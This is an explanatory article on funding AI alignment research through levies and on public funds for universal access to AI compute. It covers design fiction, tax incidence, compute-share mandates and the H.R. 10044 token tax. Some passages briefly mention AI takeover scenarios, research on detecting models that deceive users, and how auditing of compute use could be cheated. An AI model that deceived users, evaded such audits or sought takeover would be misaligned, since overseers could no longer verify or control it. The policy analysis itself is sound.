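# Alignment fees and universal-access compute funds

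## The grocery receipt and what its two charges stand for

An alignment fee is a compulsory charge that funds alignment work, meaning the research and engineering that make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers, users and society intend. A universal-access compute fund is a public fund that guarantees everyone in a defined group some use of AI models or of the computing capacity that runs them. The two appeared together in April 2026 on a fictional grocery receipt, a prop from an online workshop about a society that AI "constitutions" help to govern.

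The workshop was episode four of season seven of General Seminar, a series that the designer and engineer Julian Bleecker hosts for Near Future Laboratory, a design practice in Venice Beach, California. It took place in the week of 13 April. Near Future Laboratory's *Prophetic Research* (2026), a newsletter of 10 April, announced it for the following week, and Near Future Laboratory's *Transformation* (2026), of 20 April, placed it in the previous week.

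The organisers' photograph shows the receipt, a list of groceries and prices, held to a fridge by a magnet. General Seminar's event page, *Who Writes the Rules for AI?*, describes an alignment fee on the receipt and "what appears to be a fund" to give everyone access to AI compute. According to the caption, access to machine intelligence has become civic infrastructure in this future. A separate write-up by Near Future Laboratory mentions receipts from Erewhon, an expensive Los Angeles grocer, and suggests that the imagined society may regard such access as a fundamental right or an essential resource.

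Neither account gives a rate, names a collector or recipient, or states a rule for spending the money. The number of charges is also uncertain. A receipt records what a shopper pays, so this one most likely has a second line for a contribution to the fund, but the wording would also fit a single fee with part of the proceeds set aside for access. The organisers write "appears to be" partly because the game has them pretend they dug up the receipt and are trying to interpret it. The charge clearly applies to groceries rather than to training models, so shoppers would pay it even if they had never used an AI model. Actual proposals to tax AI would raise the money from other sources.

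### How a made-up object bears on policy

Design fiction often uses objects like this. The writer Bruce Sterling introduced the idea in his 2005 book *Shaping Things* and Bleecker refined it in 2009, according to *Generative AI and News Consumption* (2025), which invents AI news applications and tells short stories about their use. Participants assume a possible future, ask what ordinary objects people would leave behind in it, and make one. Because the object has to be specific, someone making a receipt must commit to a rule that a general discussion could leave vague. Bleecker (2022), in *What Is Design Fiction?*, compares the work to an archaeological dig in the future. Near Future Laboratory's *2025 05 Blog Archive* (2025) calls such prototypes "invitations to think about the future in a different way", and they are not meant as forecasts.

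On the seminar's timetable, small groups had 25 minutes of a 90-minute session to make their objects, and 50 minutes went to discussion. A receipt made that quickly is not evidence that an alignment fee would work or that anyone wants one.

Some researchers doubt that exercises of this kind help policy much. *Fostering Design-Policy Collaboration through Contestation* (Yu, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2026) addresses the criticism that many of them struggle to get from provocation to policy reasoning, and suggests adding an adversarial round. Its two-hour workshop on driverless vehicles split 12 human-computer interaction researchers into policy makers and designers. One policy team proposed subsidising manufacturers whose vehicles had few conflicts with humans. The designers responded with a button that let people switch off the recording needed to count the conflicts. The policy team then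 demanded a government-built conflict detector in every vehicle, which raised concerns about consent and state surveillance.

Twelve specialists in two groups cannot establish that the method works in general, but the episode is fairly relevant to the receipt. If the rate of an alignment fee depended on how well a company's model behaved, somebody would have to measure that behaviour, and the company would have a reason to try to influence the measurement. The General Seminar's published schedule has no hostile round, so probably nobody at the workshop tried to break the receipt.

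The seminar did make a claim about where people would encounter the rules. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a 79-page constitution for its model Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) describes it as a founding text for the model's values and conduct, unlike terms of service or a list of forbidden outputs. In *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore sees it as transferring to private firms a public responsibility that belongs with constitutional government. Near Future Laboratory took up Lepore's question in its workshop announcement, *General Seminar S07 E04 Constitution for AI* (2026), and complained that discussions of alignment focus on whether a model is "good" and overlook who has the authority to decide.

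The organisers' answer is that most people would never read such a document, but would meet it as fees, licences and notices. Besides the receipt, their examples included a licence to ride in an autonomous vehicle, which a person might lose after a suspension from the underlying model; a packaged legal agent for fighting parking tickets, valid only where local doctrine allowed it; and a pair of street signs, one restricting business by autonomous robots and the other marking an area with the opposite policy. General Seminar describes a future with many overlapping constitutions, including municipal, corporate and federal ones. Some of that variety exists now. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* cites Anthropic's statement to *TIME* that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. A fee that appears on receipts in one city therefore need not exist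 in the next, and both shoppers and companies can move.

### The invented quarrel over a right to access

The week before the seminar, the Laboratory had circulated *'Right to Access' AI Debates Continue*, a mock news report by the pseudonymous RagoClawhoof, set in a future where good language models run on scarce hardware. Campaigners argue that people without access to such models cannot compete for new kinds of work, and that free models are little help to communities whose equipment cannot run them well. A spokesperson for the fictional Model Manufacturers Association replies that access is a matter of convenience, saying, "We're not talking about a fundamental human right." An invented ethicist adds that good models need enormous infrastructure, and that promising them to every community without covering the cost could wreck the investment that produces them.

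Both camps can use the story's one piece of evidence, a made-up consultancy report that finds much of the weekly computing allowance goes on games, betting analysis and other passive pursuits. Manufacturers could take this as evidence that access is a luxury, while others see spare capacity that owners could barter or donate. The remaining compromises are technical or charitable. One model maker wants to give up speed and personality so that a compressed model can run on a cheap card from a corner shop, and a charity auction has given people in need access to models.

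Nobody in the story proposes a tax. Redistribution happens through charity, barter and thrift, and is compulsory only in the charges on the receipt. The story also leaves unresolved its central disagreement, over whether a person without a good model loses a livelihood or only some convenience. That is a factual question that fiction cannot settle, and real arguments for a right to compute depend heavily on it. The story's introduction disclaims prediction, hope and hype. Bleecker's sympathies show a little more in the newsletter of 13 April, where Near Future Laboratory (2026) raises the possibility that access might come to feel "less like a luxury and more like a right". The newsletter connects this with a present-day shortage of memory and hard drives, which it attributes to data-centre builders buying ahead of their needs.

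### Alignment, compute and levies

Each word on the receipt must be defined before it can be priced, and "alignment" is the hardest to define. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a standard definition of the problem, which is to ensure that AI systems behave consistently with human intentions and values and do not cause unintended harm, and says it is currently unsolved. It then broadens the term considerably, arguing that society must first align its economic system with human wellbeing and environmental sustainability. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) finds that people who use the word often disagree about what they are trying to align. On one conception, an aligned system reliably carries out the tasks its users set, so aligning it means making it better at tasks. On a variant of this, alignment depends only on whether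 the model's observable behaviour matches what users or developers want, which companies pursue through fine-tuning, the further training of an already working model.

These differences affect which work the fee would fund. Under the task conception, a company could classify ordinary product improvement as alignment and apply for the proceeds. Under the economic conception, the fee might pay for a study of growth policy. A definition that mentions developers, users and society together works for discussion, but legislators would have to specify in the statute which work qualifies.

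Researchers also use the term "alignment tax". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses it to mean the extra technical, financial and procedural burden of building an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Where alignment work improves performance, the paper uses the term "alignment subsidy" instead. The alignment tax is not a tax that governments collect, but a government could sensibly charge an alignment fee to reduce it.

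Compute is processing capacity, chiefly that of specialised chips, and AI uses it at two stages. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. In inference, somebody runs the trained model to get an answer or an action. Developers pay for training before the public uses the model, while the total cost of inference grows with every request. Providers commonly count and price inference in tokens, which are small units of text or data, often a short word or a piece of one. Near Future Laboratory's *Governance, Access, and Ethics*, a magazine layout of the access story, prints a count of 710 tokens beside 888 words. That count is low by present standards, since current models usually need more tokens than words for English text.

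"Universal access to AI compute" could therefore mean several things. A student who wants help with an essay needs inference on a model that someone else operates, while a university group building its own model needs many hours on many chips. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate the release of a model from access to it, and divide access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Someone who downloads a free model's weights still needs computing infrastructure to run them, and must be able to operate the model and get something useful from it. A fund that provided only chip time or only weights would fail most of the people it was meant for.

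A levy is any compulsory charge, whether the law classes it as a tax or a fee. Calling the charge a "fee" on the receipt would not settle how a court classes it. Earmarking, usually called hypothecation in Britain, means reserving the proceeds for a named purpose. Printing a purpose on a receipt does not earmark the money, since a government could label a charge "alignment" and still pay all of it into its general budget.

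### Why the two charges need separate treatment

The alignment fee pays for knowledge, which one person can benefit from without leaving less for others. If a research team publishes a dependable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users, every developer can apply it, and everyone who deals with AI is a little safer, including people who never paid. The access fund pays for a service, and an hour of chip time spent serving one person is unavailable to anyone else.

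A hypothetical compute fund with $1 billion a year and 100 million eligible people has $10 per person. If the eligible population doubles, the fund has $5 per person and must either raise more money or promise less. By contrast, $1 billion spent on alignment research buys the same findings whether 100 million or 200 million people benefit.

The two charges also need different measures of success. The research money should be judged by its additionality, meaning how much work it funds that would not have happened otherwise. This is hard to observe because companies already do alignment work for their own reasons. For the access money, one can count who received what, though a designer would still want to know how many of them would have bought it anyway. Failure is also easier to see on the access side, because people whom the fund turns away know it and can complain, while no one knows which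 research went undone. This gives the access fund a constituency in a budget squeeze that alignment research lacks, so a designer who pooled the money would have to expect access spending to displace research.

The two charges can conflict, since a levy on AI use would tend to make AI more expensive, while the fund makes it cheaper for the people it covers. If alignment remains unsolved, wider access also means that more people rely on systems with unfixed faults. This is a reason to have both charges, and perhaps to consider carefully which should come first.

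Anyone who wanted to introduce the receipt's alignment fee would first have to ask whether a levy is the right way to pay for alignment work, since general taxation or a legal duty on developers might do as well. A levy would then need a collector and a base, which could be revenue, tokens, chips or electricity as easily as groceries. Someone would also have to set the amount and decide who may spend it and on what research, which depends on the disputed meaning of alignment.

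The first question about access is whether people have a right to compute. They might have a liberty right, which only forbids others to stop them using it, or a claim right, which obliges someone to provide it. A legislature could also set up a fund without recognising any right. Either way, the fund must state what it owes each person, as a quantity or as a standard of service. It must then build, buy or bargain for enough capacity, and share it out when demand exceeds supply. Both charges need a legal basis and rules strong enough to stop a later government from spending the money on something else.

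## Deciding whether alignment work should be paid for by a levy

The argument for an alignment fee has four parts. First, alignment research benefits people who do not pay for it, and alignment failures harm people who neither built nor bought the system. Second, developers therefore spend less on this research than would be good for society. Third, it is fair to charge those who sell or use AI. Fourth, the money would buy research that would not otherwise happen. The first two claims, if true, justify some kind of public action, but that could as easily be a legal duty on developers. The case for a levy in particular depends on the third and fourth.

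### Why developers might spend too little

Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once and it is hard to exclude those who have not paid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance for developers of the most advanced models, describes safety research as "essentially a public good". Algorithms leak to competitors more easily than physical assets do, and whoever develops a method pays for it up front. A company that spent $50 million on a test for deception would capture only a small part of the benefit, because its rivals could read about the test and adopt it. The paper infers from this that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply, but it does not measure the shortfall.

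AI failures also harm people who neither make nor use the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make non-consensual intimate images, where the victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Liability law corrects some of this, but only up to what a company can pay. An essay in *Noema* points out that once damages would exhaust a developer's insurance and bankrupt it, any greater potential harm makes no difference to its finances. The essay suggests punitive damages as a remedy.

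Even without a levy, though, companies need well-behaved products, because customers will drop a coding assistant that deletes their files. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally led the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider, however, could invest too little, because it did not receive the full value of its safety work. The provider is the one in a position to align the underlying model, so even on this fairly optimistic account, a fee might be useful to make up the shortfall.

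Self-interest may not be enough to make a company avoid a catastrophe, even one that would ruin it along with everyone else. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of what is safe, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. If the way they discount future profits meets a certain condition, the firms still race forever, even when both start level with the safety threshold.

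The same model is awkward for supporters of the fee. If risk grows in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. Faster alignment research would then narrow the gap without removing the reason to race. A research fund would therefore need to be combined with some other restraint on developers.

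Some alignment work also speeds up capabilities. A model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product, and companies would pay for that improvement without a levy. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. A levy could therefore subsidise more powerful AI.

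The group's remedy is to require publication. A company that did capabilities research under such a rule would pay the whole cost and share the results with every competitor, so it would have little reason to do it. The rule is a good deterrent for companies but a weaker one for a public fund, because university researchers want to publish and may not mind if their work helps five developers at once. The fund would still need reviewers willing to reject projects that would mainly advance capabilities.

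### Whom it would be fair to charge

The fee is hardest to justify for the shopper with the workshop's receipt, because buying bread makes no AI system more dangerous. Everyone gains from aligned AI, including people who buy nothing, which is a reason to fund alignment work through general taxation instead.

A better reply concerns incidence, or who ultimately bears the levy. If a grocer pays a levy on its warehouse AI and adds the cost to the bill, the receipt only shows that customers bore it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that passing on the cost can even help, since higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. This works only if customers have an alternative. Shoppers do not know which grocer uses the safer model, and a fraction of a cent on a loaf would not change where they shop.

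Charging the AI industry is easier to defend. Faivre and Cen cite American tobacco companies, which pay user fees that help fund their own regulation. AI companies likewise profit from activities that create a need for public oversight. The precedent fits inspections and testing better than basic research, whose results may benefit the whole world for decades, but a levy would at least charge companies close to the source of the risk.

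### Charging for the expected harm

A corrective levy is easier to defend as fair, because it makes each actor bear the harm it imposes on others. The charge should equal the expected harm, which is the probability of the damage multiplied by its size. If a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 trillion in damage to other people, the charge is $1 million. A developer that expects to gain $5 million from the run will pay and go ahead. One that expects to gain $500,000 will cancel, and society will be better off. If the developer that goes ahead can halve the risk for $200,000, it will do so, because that cuts its levy by $500,000. This incentive works only if the tax authority can tell that the risk has halved.

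Nobody knows these probabilities, and small differences in them change the charge enormously. *Extinction Bounties* values a life at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use, and multiplies by 8.2 billion people. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction then costs about $82 billion, and a one-in-100,000 chance about $820 billion. Two honest assessors could easily disagree by far more than a factor of ten. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and a charge equal to that harm would amount to a ban. Faivre and Cen accept that the true cost is often unknown. They suggest a uniform rate as an approximation, and note that a government can deliberately set the rate too low and still collect revenue.

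Deterrence also reduces the levy's revenue. Suppose developers plan 1,000 training runs a year, each with an expected harm of $1 million. If they don't change their plans, a levy equal to the expected harm raises $1 billion. If they cancel 600 runs and halve the risk on the other 400, both expected harm and revenue fall by 80%, leaving $200 million in revenue. In general, revenue is the rate multiplied by the remaining taxed activity, so it falls when a 1% rise in the rate cuts the activity by more than 1%.

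A corrective levy discourages a harmful activity by raising its price, even if the government spends the proceeds on roads, so that purpose alone gives no reason to earmark the money for alignment. A levy meant only to raise money should fall on something people will keep doing despite the tax, and its rate should depend on the research budget rather than on an estimate of harm. Groceries meet that standard well, although taxing them would not make AI safer until someone spent the money on alignment research.

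### The data tax of 2023

A proposal from 2023 to tax training data tried to combine the two purposes. It came out of a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. In its simplest form, the tax on training a model from scratch was:

tax = γ × P × D − cap, or zero if that is negative

P is the number of parameters (the model's weights), D is the amount of training data in bytes, γ is a rate that varies with the type of data, and the cap exempts small models. A developer that trained an existing model further would pay the difference between the charges for the final and the starting model. The proposers preferred this simple multiplication partly because a steeper formula would let developers reduce their tax by feeding in the data in small portions. A steeper formula would also require knowing how large a dangerous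 model has to be. If a technical advance halved that size, the simple tax on such a model would fall by half, while an exponential tax might almost vanish.

The proposers found a rate by working backwards from a chosen tax of $1 billion for ChatGPT, which they took to have 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text. With no exemption, the rate, γ, came to about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte. At that rate, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents.

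The example shows that the formula can spare small specialised models. But the proposers put the $1 billion at 200 times the cost of the training run, and did not derive it from any estimate of harm. Few companies would pay that much, so the tax would act as a ban and raise little money for the safety research and social programmes the proposers hoped to finance.

In the comments, Lester argued that the comparison with carbon taxes fails. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much damage as one, whereas the first company to build a more capable model creates a large extra risk and those that follow with similar or weaker models add less. Lester suggested charging only models above some fraction of the leading model's size, such as 30%, and raising the levy the further a model exceeds that threshold. Lester also guessed that fewer than five firms had a realistic chance of reaching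 AGI first, and thought requiring a permit from an international body was more feasible. Another reader objected that developers could rent servers in a permissive country, or build a large model out of separately trained parts.

The point about numbers is strong because corrective taxes are most useful when a government faces too many polluters to know the circumstances of each, whereas a regulator can inspect five companies. Lester made an exception for the revenue argument, which is also the only argument for an alignment fee that still holds once permits are available.

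### Whether the money would buy extra research

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on alignment and a levy-funded body grants it another $30 million. If the developer then cuts its own alignment budget by $20 million, total spending rises by only $10 million, and two-thirds of the public money has in effect paid for something else. This can happen without bad faith, since a finance department may give a team less after it wins an outside grant. The developer always has another use for the resources. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety research, capability research and paying customers all compete for the same chips.

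A fund can limit the problem by requiring companies to maintain their own spending, or by giving the money to others. Faivre and Cen mention standards, incident reporting, evaluation tools and auditing as shared infrastructure that no single company will fully pay for. Grants for such work would displace little company spending. Grants to universities for research that companies already do are riskier, because a company that expects free results may do less itself. No alignment levy is in operation, so the size of the effect is a guess, which is a reason to start with work that companies clearly neglect.

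### Four other ways to pay

Governments could rely on voluntary pledges, offer tax credits, require developers to reserve compute for safety, or pay for research out of general taxation.

| Method | Who bears the cost | Enforceability | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The company | Weak; the company can reinterpret its promise | Unknown without audited figures |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers in general | Tax officials can check the spending, but less easily its purpose | Depends on the baseline |
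| Required compute share | The company and its customers | Needs auditors with access to company systems | Potentially high, if companies cannot relabel other work |
| General taxation | Taxpayers in general | Uses existing tax collection | High for neglected work, but exposed to annual budgets |
| Alignment levy | AI companies and their customers | Depends on what the levy falls on | Depends on who gets the money |

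#### Voluntary pledges

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that both of the team's leaders resigned and that one wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI later said that the promise had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping it. Outsiders had no audited figures to check this against.

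OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute secured by a given date. That is a fixed amount, so it becomes a smaller share of the company's compute whenever the company buys more chips. People also misread the size of the promise. ARI, for example, describes it as 20% of OpenAI's compute budget.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in the same year, took a different approach. Its AI Safety Fund began with a little over $10 million from companies and philanthropists for independent researchers. Because the money went to outsiders, it probably displaced little company spending. But the sum was small by the industry's standards, and the donors had no obligation to give again.

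American policy still relies on voluntary promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new set of promises on 29 September 2026. The accord's four points focus on independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These auditors could one day check a promise about research spending, which would remove the main weakness of OpenAI's pledge.

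#### Tax credits

ARI proposes a 25% tax credit for companies that invest in AI security research and responsible development. A company would qualify only if it spent more than in the previous year, published its findings (with redactions for security) and maintained a public risk management policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

The requirement to exceed last year's spending is meant to ensure that the credit supports research that would not otherwise happen. The memo's wording leaves unclear whether the credit applies only to the increase or to the whole amount. If a company raises its spending from $100 million to $140 million, a credit on the increase costs taxpayers $10 million, while a credit on the whole amount costs them $35 million for the same $40 million of extra research. A baseline that moves every year also rewards a company for alternating between $50 million and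 $100 million, since every second year counts as an increase. A baseline averaged over several years would be harder to exploit.

Companies could also relabel other work to claim the credit, since ARI's eight qualifying areas include data privacy and human-AI collaboration as well as alignment. A credit also gives little immediate help to a company without taxable profits, unless the government pays it in cash.

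Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* proposes adding credits for consumers who buy safe AI and escalating tax penalties for companies that do not comply. The penalties would fund public safety research, but like other deterrents they are an unreliable source of funds, because they raise no money if companies comply.

#### A required share of compute

A law requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety is in effect a levy in kind, except that the company keeps the compute. The AI Futures Project would set the minimum at around 5% at first, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively used it all for capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the rules worked. Companies would also have to use about 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. They could meet the safety requirement by donating compute to non-profit researchers,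 which would make the requirement very similar to a levy.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post of 19 November, asks for the same share once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd puts safety at 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. For the trigger, ptd starts from what was arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, which cost about $3–6 billion when the best public model scored 169, and assumes that danger doubles every five points. By 205 that makes a 147-fold increase, to somewhere between $440 billion and $880 billion, which is comparable to the $700 billion that ptd gives for the worst nuclear disaster. The post admits that this is a heavy simplification. What a reactor's builders spend on safety also says little about how much research AI needs,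 so the 25% is more useful as an opening bid than as an estimate.

Any such rule needs a way to check how the chips are used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. Their illustrative company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research and 4% to research with little effect on capabilities. In their example of a slower pace, the 4% rises to 11%. Their main aim is delay, and they estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would postpone an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year.

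In the longer web version, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest fortnightly reports, which they want included in financial disclosures as soon as possible so that a false figure would carry legal liability. They concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the illustrative company's entire 4%. An auditor could then enforce a 25% minimum fairly well, but could hardly tell whether a company had met a 5% minimum.

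Gan's model compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. A developer starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. Taking compute from customers worsens their service at once. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and also delays the day when that research ends and its chips can serve customers. With Gan's baseline figures, if customers would get more than 63.5% of the compute after development finishes, they lose less service for a given reduction in risk when the extra compute comes from their share. If they would get less than 63.5%, they lose less when it comes from capability research.

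According to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that funding alignment work from capability research costs less than funding it from customers. This favours a charge on development over an alignment fee on AI use. The results depend on assumed risks, so the model's probabilities are not forecasts. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is assumed to be 75%, early safety work at customers' expense lowers it to 51% in the model. If it is assumed to be 25%, the same work lowers it to 14%.

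#### General taxation and the case for earmarking

General taxation fits the public-good argument best, since everyone benefits and nearly everyone pays. The government doesn't need to define AI to collect the money, and it can increase the research budget without waiting for the industry to grow. But current US funding is small. Faivre and Cen report at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the 2026 fiscal year, with up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute has requested $73 million for 2027. Faivre and Cen consider annual appropriations a weak basis for work that has to continue regardless of each year's political priorities.

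General taxation has its own unfairness, because workers, including those whose jobs AI threatens, would pay most of the cost of making AI safe. In *Taxing AI to serve public good*, O'Neil (2025), of the Rockefeller Foundation, estimates that about 85% of US federal revenue comes from taxing people and their work. O'Neil favours an AI tax and compares an earmarked version to the American gasoline tax, which funds highways, and the British television fee, which supports the BBC. But O'Neil lists safety research as only one of six possible uses, along with grid upgrades, education technology, worker training, open-source models and mental health protections. A law that earmarked the proceeds for "AI-related causes" could leave alignment with almost nothing.

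According to Gan, the economist Charles Jones ends *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the specialised chips that AI uses, should fund safety research. The economics of public goods shows why the public should pay for some alignment research, but not that it needs a special fee to do so, because a legislature could fund the work by reliably voting the money each year. Faivre and Cen note that earmarking revenue makes it harder to respond to changing needs.

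The better arguments for a levy are practical. It puts more of the cost on the industry, and earmarking the revenue may protect the research from annual budget fights. In the United States, Congress can also pass tax measures by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while a compute requirement would often need a supermajority. Revenue would tend to rise as the industry grew, roughly in line with the need for research, but it would fall in a slump even though the models already in use would be no safer.

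## Choosing what the levy falls on and who collects it

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate, plus five general tax reforms. Ramzanali does not recommend any one of them. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that people are debating which tax to adopt before settling what a tax should achieve.

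An alignment fee is meant to pay for research every year, so it should be charged on something that officials can measure, that companies cannot easily avoid, and that yields a steady income. The fee is also fairer if this levy base is close to the source of the risk. Legislators need to know who will end up paying it.

| Base | Can officials measure it? | Can payers avoid it? | Does it track risk? | Is the yield steady? | Who bears it? |
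|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail purchases | Yes, from shops' sales records | Hardly | No | Very | Shoppers, especially poorer ones |
| Tokens | By value, fairly well; by number, poorly | By recounting tokens or running a model privately | Partly, through use | Only as a percentage of value | AI buyers and sellers |
| AI revenue | Yes, once the law defines it | By bundling, or running a model privately | Partly; it misses unsold models | Fairly; it follows the industry | AI buyers and sellers |
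| Training compute | At large sites, with access to records | By training abroad | Best of the seven | No; a few large runs dominate | Developers first, then customers |
| Data-centre electricity | Yes, from meters | By building abroad | Weakly | Yes | Operators, their tenants and customers |
| Chips | Yes, at sale or import | By installing them abroad | Partly, through capacity | No; it follows investment | Chip buyers and makers |
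| Training data | Poorly | By using synthetic data | Weakly | Uncertain | Developers, and perhaps people who sell data |

Hardly anyone has designed an AI levy with alignment in mind. By June 2026, progressives in Congress were proposing measures such as token taxes and an excise tax on data-centre energy, as Roll Call reported in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), and most of their plans would spend the money on workers or local communities. One reason for these proposals is the fear that governments will lose revenue as AI replaces taxed labour. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a worst-case estimate that tax revenue in developed countries could fall by 15%. An alignment fee could use the same tax base as one of these proposals but spend the money on alignment.

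### Groceries, and who ends up paying

A fee on groceries, like the one on the workshop's receipt, is a very good way to raise money. Suppose 100 million households each spend $6,000 a year on groceries. A fee of 0.1% would cost each household $6 and raise $600 million, and shops that already collect sales tax could add it to the same return. People also keep buying food in a recession. But the fee has no connection with AI risk, and it takes a larger share of income from poorer households. A household with an income of $30,000 would pay 0.02% of it, while one with $300,000 that spends twice as much on food would pay $12, or 0.004%.

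A fee that varied with a grocer's use of AI would be better justified, but somebody would have to work out how much of the price of a loaf came from an inventory-forecasting model. Charging the company that sells the model would be much simpler.

That would not necessarily spare the shopper. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who legally owes a tax, from the remitter, who sends the money to the government. With a sales tax, the buyer is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter. Incidence depends on neither. In a competitive market, it depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to prices:

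buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity in absolute value)

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when its price changes by 1%. If the elasticity of supply is 2 and the elasticity of demand is 1, buyers bear 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, of the levy. If the levy raises $300 million, buyers pay $200 million of it through higher prices, and sellers absorb the other $100 million. The split is the same whether buyers or sellers legally owe the levy.

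For AI, the elasticities probably change over time. While chips are scarce, providers cannot expand quickly, and if the supply elasticity is only 0.5, the buyers' share falls to one third. Sellers also bear more if customers can easily switch to something untaxed. With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 4, buyers again bear one third. Over a decade, companies can build as many data centres as customers will pay for, so supply becomes more elastic and more of the levy reaches buyers. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes many competing sellers, whereas only a few companies sell the most advanced models. Many of their customers are businesses that would pass on part of the cost, so a little of an AI levy would end up in the price of groceries anyway, though it would not be itemised on receipts.

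### Fixed charges and percentages

Tokens are an obvious base for the levy because providers already bill by them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes several such proposals. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10% surcharge on token bills, reserving the proceeds for displaced workers.

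Wossnig reports several of Dave Friedman's objections to Cuban's idea, including that providers write their own tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If a provider redesigns its tokeniser so that the same text takes 20% fewer tokens, a fixed charge per token brings in 20% less, although use of the model has not changed. A fixed charge would also cost more in languages that tokenisers divide into more pieces.

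Falling prices cause a bigger problem for a fixed charge. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a task costs $1 today and carries a fixed charge of one cent, or 1%. If the task still uses the same number of tokens a year later, the same performance costs about 7.7 cents, and the charge is 13% of that. After two years the price is about 0.6 cents and the charge is 169% of it, whereas a percentage charge would still be 1%.

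Epoch's figure does not measure the average price of a token, which may fall far more slowly because customers keep moving to newer and more expensive models. Friedman puts the fall in token prices at about 200-fold a year, which shows how much these figures depend on what is compared. By any of these measures, a legislature that fixed a charge in cents would have to keep revising it.

### The American bill on tokens and revenue

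H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, avoids the problem by using percentages. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it with two other Democrats on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

A company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). These rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%. The legislation tracker PRIA, in *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, says the bill measures unemployment by U-4, which counts people who have given up looking for work as well as the officially unemployed. PRIA also notes exclusions for some research and non-profit uses.

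Because the token rate is lower, the token calculation sets the levy only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. Suppose a company earns $10 billion from AI, which gives $300 million under the revenue calculation. If its tokens are worth $12 billion, the token calculation gives $240 million, so the company pays $300 million. If it also runs a popular free chatbot, so that its tokens are worth $20 billion, the token calculation gives $400 million, and it pays that instead.

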